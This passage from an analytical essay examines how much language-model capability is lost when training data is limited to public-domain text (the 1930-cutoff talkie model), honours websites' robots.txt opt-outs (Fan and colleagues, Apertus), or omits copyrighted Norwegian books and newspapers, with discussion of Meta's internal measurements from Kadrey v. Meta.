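| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
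| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

On HellaSwag, talkie scores only about as well as GPT-2 XL, which is seven years old and an eighth of its size. Luo and colleagues did not test the modern twin, but it would probably score far higher than talkie. In Nezhurina and colleagues' experiment, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 67 on HellaSwag after training on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. So either the "similar" average for language understanding hides a large gap on everyday scenes, or that average did not include HellaSwag.

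The same experiment allows a rough comparison with openly licensed text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the Comma mixture scored 53 on HellaSwag and 63 on ARC-Easy, both higher than talkie, using less than a sixth of the compute. Nezhurina and colleagues gave their models ten worked examples before each question, which raises scores, so the margin is uncertain. Still, modern openly licensed text seems to yield much more capability per token than old books and newspapers alone.

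The last two columns of the table come from a test of whether old models fail on HellaSwag because of its topics or its wording. Luo and colleagues first removed every question that seemed to need knowledge from after 1800, which left scenes of cooking, fishing, animal care and family life, but scores hardly changed. They then had Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrite the scenes in the prose of the period, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B's score fell 12 points, to less than two points above talkie's.

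Luo and colleagues conclude that a mismatch of style strongly affects benchmark scores. That is plainly true of Qwen3-4B, and the two smaller historical models gained about four points when the questions were rewritten in old prose. Talkie gained only one point, which could be chance, so modern wording does not seem to be what limits its score. But the rewriting may have made the questions harder for every model, in which case talkie's nearly unchanged score hides a real gain from the familiar style.

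### Can a model from 1930 write Python?

Levine and colleagues also tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes on HumanEval, the Python programming test. The prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a model was counted as solving a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts worked.

The old-text models did much worse than the web-trained ones, whose training text includes code, although they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of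 inverse functions. It may, but with a hundred attempts, the model could also have made the one-character change by chance.

More training on code narrows the gap. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained talkie further on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair, and did the same with a web-trained base, which Featherless' *talkie web coder* identifies as talkie's twin. Both then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in real projects. Talkie solved 4.5% of them and the twin 5.8%, or about 20 tasks against 26. Talkie's five runs ranged from 16 to 23 tasks, so the difference is small but may well be real. However, both scores are very low, and two models that fail nearly every task will have similar scores whatever they learned beforehand. Talkie had also read a great deal of modern material by then, so the result is better evidence of how to repair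 a gap than of what old text teaches.

### The cost of bad scans

Nobody published digital text in 1930, so every word in talkie's corpus comes from scanned paper that software converted into letters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Older OCR programs can handle only clean pages with simple layouts. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the words "lovely emerald green" came out as "l^^ely e^merald ^reen".

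Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts, with the same amount of computing, and averaging the results over 63 tests. Models trained on conventional OCR text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic rules that find and fix garbled character patterns raised this to 68%.

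Levine and colleagues do not define learning efficiency, and the size of the loss depends on what they mean by it. If they mean computing, a model that reads the cleaned scans wastes about a third of its training. That would probably lower its scores only slightly, since Comma gained less than two points outside programming from twice as many tokens. If they mean how far scores rise above guessing, the scans alone could explain most of what talkie lacks. They write of "performance" for a given amount of compute, which favours the second meaning but doesn't settle it.

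In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, the hobbyist Constantin (2026) describes running into the same problem by accident. He fed a tiny test model its files in alphabetical order, so the clean books came first. When the model reached a badly scanned collection of London texts, its predictions got steadily worse. The switch to a new kind of text may have caused some of the decline, but Constantin blamed the broken words and sentences, and he made no progress until he began to filter out the bad documents.

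Newer OCR programs, built on models that process both images and text, make fewer mistakes. But they also add text that isn't on the page, and Levine and colleagues found that they tended to insert modern facts into old pages. The team is therefore building its own OCR system and plans to transcribe talkie's whole corpus again. Money and better software can fix the problem of bad scans, but they can't shorten a copyright term.

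### Old text and public-domain text are different things

Talkie's training text differs from its twin's in age, subject matter and transcription quality as well as copyright status, so the gap between the two models is a poor estimate of the capability lost by training only on public-domain text.

Copyright status affects a model's capability only by determining which documents a developer may include, and a cutoff at 1930 excludes far more than copyright requires. The public domain also includes new reports by US federal agencies, so a developer who used only public-domain text could still teach a model about DNA and the moon landings. Levine and colleagues left such text out because they wanted a model limited to what was known in 1930, which is useful for studying forecasting and invention.

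Judging by the filtered questions, the age of the text accounts for about half of the knowledge gap. It probably also accounts for some of the rest, because the filter removes questions about later events and ideas but doesn't correct errors in the old text, such as mistaken chemistry in a textbook. Old text also contains the prejudices of its time.

The effect of subject matter is harder to assess. Libraries kept books and bound periodicals, but threw away or never received most of what ordinary people wrote down. TypewriterLM is an extreme case because nearly 98% of its corpus comes from Harvard's library. Talkie's newspapers give it a wider range, and cookbooks and etiquette manuals describe daily life, but nothing from 1930 resembles millions of people explaining to each other online how to fix things. This gap may be why Talkie scores 15 points below Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag's timeless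 topics. Bad scans would explain the lower score equally well, and Qwen3-4B also had far more training.

Training a third model on copyrighted books from the 1990s, scanned with the same old software, would help separate the effect of the text's age from the other differences. Its lead over talkie would come mostly from its newer text, and its gap from the web-trained twin would come mostly from scan quality and subject matter. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest reading is that the gap between talkie and its twin overstates the loss from a public-domain rule, because a sensible developer would add modern government text and pay for better transcription. The overstatement may be modest for everyday common sense, because training on KL3M's government documents, many of them recent, gave the lowest HellaSwag score in the comparison by Kandpal and colleagues.

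### How later text gets in

A cutoff date excludes newer text only if the documents are dated correctly. Levine and colleagues screened talkie's corpus with a classifier that flags short phrases typical of text written after 1930, but it missed some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

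Facts from after the cutoff date enter the training data through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that a later editor added to an old book. Luo and colleagues found another source in their own corpus. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so a journal founded before 1913 can bring in volumes from decades later. TypewriterLM learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way.

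Little text from after the cutoff seems to have leaked into talkie's training data. Luo and colleagues asked its chat version about 1,025 events from after the cutoff, and it showed real knowledge of 0.9% of them, compared with 53% of earlier events. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's average surprise per token, the quantity that training reduces, on short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rises after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, as expected if most later text had stayed out of the training data. Leaks on this scale can hardly have changed talkie's benchmark scores.

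Willison (2026), in his blog post *Introducing talkie*, described the base model's training data as "entirely out of copyright", but some of it may not be. A model can only have learned about the United Nations from something written after 1930. Some of that writing may be in the public domain for other reasons, but outsiders cannot check, because the talkie page on Hugging Face offered three models and no dataset at the end of May 2026.

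Older texts are no easier to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model of Classical Chinese on works composed before 1840, using collections that carry no publication dates. His first method assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so it filed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, under the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644 except a small amount of twentieth-century material, which should have been excluded.

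Liu rebuilt the corpus using a modern language model, which classified the books but contributed no text, and rules that deleted paragraphs containing names and dates that were too recent. A search for those same names then found almost nothing, but as he points out, this shows only that the rules had run. When he searched for other signs of later writing, which the rules did not cover, he found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Anyone certifying a corpus as free of copyright faces the same problem, because an ancient text may come with an editor's notes that are still protected.

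### Chat training with a modern judge

To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works of the period. Talkie still followed instructions badly. They then had it write answers to invented requests, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge them, and trained it towards the answers that were judged better. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

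Claude is a modern model with modern preferences. Levine and colleagues admit that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version came out of it "speaking in listicles". The conversations with Claude Opus are a more direct problem because they put a modern model's text into the training set, and Kandpal and colleagues ruled out such text for the Common Pile. So only the base model, leaks aside, can show what out-of-copyright text can do.

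In the test of historical events by Luo and colleagues, the base version of talkie recalled 2.9% of pre-cutoff events with the right year, and the chat version recalled 34.5%. Most of the increase probably comes from learning to answer a question at all, but nobody has ruled out that Claude's side of the conversations supplied some of the facts.

TypewriterLM's makers used a stricter method, allowing only answers built from the words of a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words. They used modern models to write some of the questions and to filter the results. Of their two chat versions, the one trained on more examples followed instructions about as well as talkie on three of four measures, but it recalled only 6.2% of events. The strict method may not have caused the poor recall, since TypewriterLM is smaller than talkie and was trained on far less text.

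### The larger successor

Levine and colleagues announced that they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their post still gave the release date as "this summer", and the model does not appear to have come out by early December. They also estimate that their corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022.

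## How much is lost by honouring websites' opt-outs?

A developer who honours opt-outs gives up far less text than one who trains only on openly licensed work. Text can be used unless the website opts out, so most of what remains is still under copyright. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) objects that such a system opts everyone in by default, and that rights holders can't always influence the robots.txt file that covers their work. A freelance writer, for example, doesn't control the file of the magazine that published their article.

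The best measurement of the effect of honouring opt-outs is in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), who found no clear loss on general benchmarks and some signs of a loss in medicine. They sometimes call the remaining text "fully open data", but they mean only that its sites had not opted out.

### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues started with the educational web corpus FineWeb-Edu. Its text comes from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys a site's robots.txt file on the day it visits. If the owner blocks crawlers later, the pages already collected stay in the archive. Fan and colleagues therefore checked each site's file as of January 2025 and deleted documents from sites that blocked AI crawlers such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This removed 8% of the tokens.

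The data compliance gap is the effect of that deletion on a benchmark:

gap = score of a model trained on the whole corpus − score of a model trained on what is left.

Fan and colleagues measured the gap with two kinds of controlled comparison. The exact method is to train two models from scratch, one with the excluded text and one without it. The other method uses less compute. It starts with a single model trained only on permitted text and continues its training for a short final stretch, once with more permitted text and once with some of the excluded text mixed in. This also resembles the situation of a developer who obtains the excluded text late, for instance by buying a licence.

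Both methods understate the advantage of a developer who ignores robots.txt altogether. Common Crawl did not collect pages that robots.txt blocked at the time of its crawl, so even the "whole" corpus lacks them. For example, articles that a newspaper published after blocking Common Crawl are missing from both sides of the comparison.

The sites that lost the most documents were mainly publishers of news, science and technology, and health information. Otherwise the corpus hardly changed, though the shares of news and science fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose. This is fortunate for the developer, because a shortage of everyday writing seems to be what hurts models trained on openly licensed text.

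Honouring opt-outs can also exclude text that the stricter licence rule would allow. The most heavily filtered sites include Stack Exchange, whose openly licensed answers are a major part of the Comma mixture, and BioMed Central, an open-access publisher of medical research. A robots.txt file sets limits on crawling but doesn't change the licence on the text, so a developer may be able to get the same articles legitimately from another archive.

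### No clear loss on general benchmarks

For the exact measurement, Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They trained a third model on a corpus that excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. The table gives the published average of ten tests and the scores on six of them. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

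| Training corpus | Average | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the opted-out sites | 42.5 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without them | 42.8 | 69.1 | 32.8 | 42.0 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Without them or the news publishers | 42.6 | 69.1 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 70.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The model trained without the opted-out sites scored 0.3 points higher on average. That lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. It is hard to see why removing newspapers and medical sites would help a model work out what a sentence refers to. WinoGrande has roughly 1,270 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The randomness of training adds more error, but Fan and colleagues report only one run per corpus, so how much it adds is unknown.

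Without WinoGrande, the three averages are 41.4, 41.1 and 41.4, so the 0.3-point lead becomes a 0.3-point deficit. The experiment is good evidence against a loss of several points, but it can't distinguish no loss from a loss of half a point.

The three-way tie on HellaSwag is probably the most informative result. The Comma mixture trailed FineWeb by about eight points on the same test at a similar model size. A developer who honours opt-outs can still train on the blogs and hobby sites that a licence rule excludes, and the loss of everyday common sense disappears.

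The third model, trained without the news publishers, produced a more surprising result. Its scores did not fall on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time, where newspapers ought to help most. Fan and colleagues conclude that newspapers may matter less than people expect. But plenty of news remained in the corpus on other sites, and removing newspapers from a web crawl is a different test from adding a newspaper archive to a corpus that has none.

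These models were also small. They scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, the score expected from guessing on its five-option questions, so that test could not have shown any loss. Both main models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss from having 8% less text.

### Tables, false claims and medicine

Fan and colleagues did find losses on a set of factual questions called Pinocchio. The model trained without the opted-out sites was noticeably worse at recalling facts from tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting false claims written to fool a language model. They suggest that scientific and biomedical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but they did not test either explanation.

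Honouring opt-outs also tilts the remaining news towards less reliable sources, which may matter. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites research by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found that, among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. An educational filter like FineWeb-Edu's presumably removes some of the worst sources.

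The evidence on medicine comes from the method that needs less compute. Fan and colleagues took models already trained on 90 billion or 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained them on another 10 billion or 100 billion. In some runs they added back excluded sites from one field. The table shows scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research papers, and on the health and science questions in Pinocchio.

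| Text in the final stretch | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens in all | Health and science facts, 100 billion | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Health and science facts, 1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted text only | 57.4 | 41.5 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| Plus news sites | 57.2 | 41.3 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Plus medical sites | 57.0 | 42.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Plus maths and science sites | 56.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

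After the longer training, restoring the medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the health and science score by 2.4. After the shorter training, one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.4. Restoring maths and science sites raised the health and science score by 1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 2.4-point gain is about twice that, so it is probably real, but the 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA could easily be chance.

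Medicine may also stand out because there was more medical data. The excluded medical sites, which include WebMD, Healthline and the journals of the American Medical Association, hold about 10 billion tokens, compared with about one billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the maths and science sites. Fan and colleagues added each field in proportion to its size, so the medical run had by far the best chance of showing an effect.

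### Copies that survive the filter

Honouring a website's opt-out removes its pages from the corpus, but copies of its articles may remain on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word pieces with articles on the *New York Times* site. These documents made up 0.354% of the corpus before filtering and 0.267% after. The filter kept one personal blog that had republished a *Times* report on a quantum computing laboratory, because the blog did not block crawlers.

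Sites that opt out also republish text from elsewhere. The health news site Medical Xpress had opted out, but many of its pages repeat press releases and agency reports that also appear on sites that hadn't. Most of the matches with Stack Exchange were passages that it and the other site had both quoted from a third source, such as a stanza of Poe's "The Raven".

This helps explain why the measured gap is so small, and it weakens the ethical case for the method. No newspaper owns a fact, and a model can learn it from any site that reports it. But the blog's copy of the *Times* article is still the newspaper's work, which the newspaper had asked developers not to use. As in licence laundering, the copy loses the owner's terms. Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider filtering by site the most practical method available.

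### Memorisation

Removing the *Times* site should at least make a model less likely to recite its articles. Fan and colleagues gave each model the first 256 tokens of *Times* articles from a sample of 12,800 and compared its continuation with the original. The longest matching stretch averaged 23.1 for the model trained with the opted-out sites and 21.3 for the model trained without them. They don't give a unit, but it is most likely characters, in which case both figures are about four words.

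So the model memorised little at this size in the first place. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model with far more training, averaged 31.0. Deleting the other news publishers' text as well lowered the smaller model's figure only to 21.1, which suggests that most of the remaining overlap consists of common phrases and surviving copies.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about the content of the articles. The model trained with the opted-out sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the model trained without them answered 27.5%. The difference is about one standard error, and both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, though Fan and colleagues count it as a loss of knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles. It may have learned the answers from the *Times* itself or from other reports, or worked some of them out.

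### Apertus

The largest models built under this rule are the Apertus models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first versions, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one took about 7,000 times as much computing as one of Fan and colleagues' 100-billion-token runs.

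The team took the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. It fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025 and applied them to everything crawled between 2013 and 2024. If it couldn't find a file, it kept the site. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish the training data, and with OLMo 2, whose makers do. The scores below are for the models before chat training. The HellaSwag scores should not be compared with earlier ones, because the scoring seems stricter.

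| Model | Average of six language tests | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 8B** | 65.8 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 60.1 | 78.7 | 71.9 |
| **Apertus 70B** | 67.5 | 64.0 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 56.5 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 67.5 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 71.9 |

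Apertus does about as well as its rivals on questions about everyday scenes and practical problems, as Fan and colleagues' results would predict. On MMLU's exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter version scores 10.7 points below Llama and 18.1 below Qwen. The gap is similar in programming and mathematics after chat training, where Apertus averages 54.4, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 74.6 for Qwen2.5 72B.

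Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes users who blame the model's weaknesses at least partly on its training data. One of them estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

But this is not a controlled comparison, because Apertus differs from its rivals in several other ways. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. Most of the rival chat models, unlike Apertus, had extra training on problems with checkable answers, which improves mathematics and code. Its makers also used only permissively licensed code, which is a separate restriction from honouring opt-outs.

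The larger model also seems to have trained badly. It scores only 3.6 points above the smaller one on MMLU and lower on ARC's science questions (70.6 against 72.7), although both were trained on much the same text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, got better results when they continued its training with double the peak learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. They concluded that the original rate was probably too low. The Apertus scores have so many other possible explanations that they are weak evidence of how much capability is lost by honouring opt-outs, but they do show that a team can build a useful 70-billion-parameter model under that rule.

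Apertus also has a more direct defence against recitation than leaving sites out. During training, the software ignores about 2% of tokens, scattered through the text, when it adjusts the model. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so when it starts to repeat a passage, it tends to diverge from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted extracts from Project Gutenberg books in the corpus and found that this method strongly suppressed recitation, even of extracts that appeared 128 times.

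Xu and colleagues give an example of how much the opt-out rule depends on treating silence as permission. For version 1.5, which also handles images and sound, they considered a large collection of web pages with pictures. Excluding the sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of it. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were in their database would have removed about 96%, because for most of the collection nobody had checked what the owners wanted.

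### Will the gap widen?

Fan and colleagues measured the gap using opt-outs from January 2025, and the number of opt-outs has been rising. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises an audit of three large web corpora by Longpre and colleagues. They found that robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, the restrictions covered more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45% of the tokens in C4, one of the three corpora. Neither Fan and colleagues nor the Apertus team filtered by terms of service, so a developer who did would lose far more text.

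In the most detailed recent count, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because the site lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the share was 4.30%, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

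The percentage of sites that opt out understates the loss of text, because popular sites opt out much more often. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% had opted out.

Many website owners didn't choose to opt out themselves. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, seems to have added an opt-out to its standard robots.txt file in August or September 2026. That default accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Such defaults appear on 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while settings that owners must switch on appear on at most 2.1%.

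The effect on a model depends on which companies change their defaults. Shop pages are mostly product listings, so losing them should do little harm. If a large blogging platform opted its blogs out by default, developers who honour opt-outs would lose the personal writing that has so far kept their models from falling behind on everyday common sense. Under the Apertus rule, they would lose old posts as well as new ones. Squarespace, which hosts many small sites, offers an opt-out setting but leaves it off by default, and 0.19% of its sites in Lawenda's data use it.

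Some blocking also happens outside robots.txt. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of internet traffic, moved in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default. Lawenda describes the change more narrowly, saying that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether to block them. These blocks don't appear in the robots.txt files he counted. They stop crawlers from collecting new pages but don't remove old ones from existing archives.

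The gap will therefore probably widen first in knowledge of recent events and new medical research, which the usual benchmarks hardly test. On general benchmarks, it may stay close to zero as long as bloggers and the companies that host them leave their sites open. Nobody appears to have repeated Fan and colleagues' experiment using the opt-outs of 2026.

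## What do copyrighted books and newspapers add?

Fan and colleagues removed news sites from a web crawl, but such crawls contain few complete books or paywalled newspaper articles. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) added about half a million protected books and 47 million newspaper texts to a Norwegian corpus. Scores rose by about 7% in models trained from scratch, but by less than 1% in models that started from an existing, mostly English model.

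The study began after Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation in late 2023 if developers trained on their work. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library for evidence to help design a payment scheme. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. The rights holders agreed to the research on the understanding that nobody would release the models trained on their material.

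### The Norwegian experiment

The base corpus has 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports, out-of-copyright books and some newspapers. The extended corpus brings the total to 82 billion by adding 18 billion words of protected books, 9 billion of protected newspapers and about 15 billion of other text, mostly web pages and code, which the team included to keep the balance of languages steady. Over a third of the added text is therefore not the material under study. The experiment also measures only what protected books and newspapers add to a corpus that already has ordinary web text. They might add more to an openly licensed corpus, which has less everyday prose.

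De la Rosa and colleagues trained four main models of 7 billion parameters on roughly 260 billion tokens each. Two started from scratch and two from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The team tested them on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills, each scored out of 100.

| Skill | Base | Extended | Base, from Mistral | Extended, from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether reviews are positive | 69.5 | 77.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
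| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 54.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 61.1 |
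| **Total** | 414.0 | 441.8 | 480.3 | 483.0 |

For the models trained from scratch, the total score rose by 6.7%, or about three points per skill. Over 90% of that gain came from three skills: Norwegian grammar and idiom, summarising, and judging reviews. World knowledge rose by 2.3 points, which is surprisingly little for text from a national library.

### Which genres helped

To separate the effects of the genres, the team continued training the from-scratch base model on nine selections from the protected text, with a separate run of 10,000 steps (about 42 billion tokens) for each.

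| Text added | Billion words | Total | Change | Grammar and idiom | Translation | Variety and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | – | 414.0 | – | 38.3 | 41.6 | 59.7 |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% | 54.5 | 40.5 | 61.1 |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% | 58.2 | 52.9 | 60.9 |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% | 53.8 | 40.6 | 61.0 |
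| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% | 52.1 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| Books first written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% | 53.0 | 38.9 | 60.8 |
| Nonfiction | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% | 52.5 | 38.9 | 60.1 |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% | 51.7 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% | 43.6 | 37.0 | 62.2 |
| Fiction | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% | 41.2 | 37.3 | 64.3 |

Newspapers added twice as much to the total score as books did, with half as many words, but their lead depends entirely on translation. The newspaper model scored 52.9 on translation, while every other selection containing newspapers scored about 40. Without translation, newspapers added 15 points to the total and books added 16. The translation score also seems easy to raise by other means, since it rose 17 points when the team trained the base model on nearly 5,000 instructions written by research assistants.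 Nonfiction combined with newspapers scored highest of the nine selections, with or without translation.

Fiction made the model's writing more varied than any other selection did, but lowered its scores for reading comprehension, summarising, translation and truthfulness. De la Rosa and colleagues conclude that fiction seems to be detrimental, which is probably too strong because they didn't train the base model for 10,000 more steps on its own corpus for comparison. Some of the gains in the table may reflect the extra training, and some of the losses may come from finishing training on a narrow selection of text. All nine models got worse at reading comprehension and summarising, whichever selection they were trained on, while the extended model, which had the same genres mixed in throughout training, got better at both.

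The gains in grammar and in judging reviews are the most reliable, since all nine models improved on both, though the review test may favour models trained on newspapers because it uses the kind of professional reviews that newspapers print. Every model's world knowledge score stayed within 1.5 points of the base model's. This suggests that the copyrighted text mostly improved the models' Norwegian and added few facts that the tests could detect.

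### Why a small language needs its books more

Starting from Mistral added 66 points to the base model's total, more than twice what the books and newspapers added to a model trained from scratch. When training started from Mistral, the books and newspapers added only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the amount of text matters more than its quality or legal status, and a model already trained on a great deal of text gains little from more. The second is that Mistral may already have been trained on similar material, possibly including copyrighted books. The company doesn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't check. If the second explanation is right, the 2.7 points understate the value of copyrighted text, because both models had already benefited from it. They call their choice of starting model a notable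 flaw and say they should have used one with documented data, such as OLMo.

Before the team trained it on Norwegian, the original Mistral model scored 58.9 on world knowledge, higher than every model the team trained, but only 31.5 on Norwegian grammar and idiom, lower than all of them. A model can apparently learn facts in English and use them in Norwegian, but it needs Norwegian text to learn the language's grammar and idiom.

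Good Norwegian text is scarce outside libraries and newspaper archives. The copyrighted books and newspapers contain two thirds as many words as the base corpus, even though the team had already enlarged that corpus with Swedish, Danish, English and code. The same amount of English would be about 0.1% of Qwen3's training text. English has far more books than Norwegian, but it also has a vast supply of well-written web pages.

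Other kinds of training can make up part of the difference. Training the main models on the 5,000 instructions reduced the gap between the two from-scratch models from 28 points to 13. The base model with instructions (445.4) also scored slightly higher than the extended model without them (441.8).

### What Meta measured

The most revealing evidence for English comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. The lawsuit made several of Meta's internal measurements public, and they don't agree with each other.

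The earliest evidence is unfavourable to books. In 2022 Meta downloaded more than two million works of fiction from LibGen, a pirate library, to find out whether such books were worth licensing. An internal note reported that results from that December showed the "upside from using these is negligible", while the legal limits were significant. The plaintiffs put the note before the court in *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) to argue that Meta had copied millions of books for a test and then trained no Llama model on that copy, so a defence based on training couldn't excuse the copying. They weren't trying to prove that novels are useless to a language model.

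Another internal document reports clear gains from controlled comparisons. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Adding fiction alone improved it by 6%. Gains on SocialIQA, the test of social situations, reached 5.5%. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, posted charts of these results from the court file in April 2025. The plaintiffs probably submitted the document, since it supports their claim that Meta profited from books.

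These percentages are rough, and it is unclear whether they are percentage points or relative improvements. It is also odd that fiction alone did better than fiction with other books. The results conflict with the Norwegian finding that fiction lowered reading comprehension. The most likely reason is that De la Rosa and colleagues finished their model's training on fiction, whereas Meta seems to have mixed books into a larger corpus.

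Meta's lawyers made a different argument, that a single book adds almost nothing to a model. One of the company's expert witnesses testified that a single book changed Llama's performance by less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, "a meaningless change no different from noise". In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta therefore argued that no market for licensing the authors' books could form, because no developer would pay enough for a book to justify negotiating with its author, let alone with hundreds of thousands of authors.

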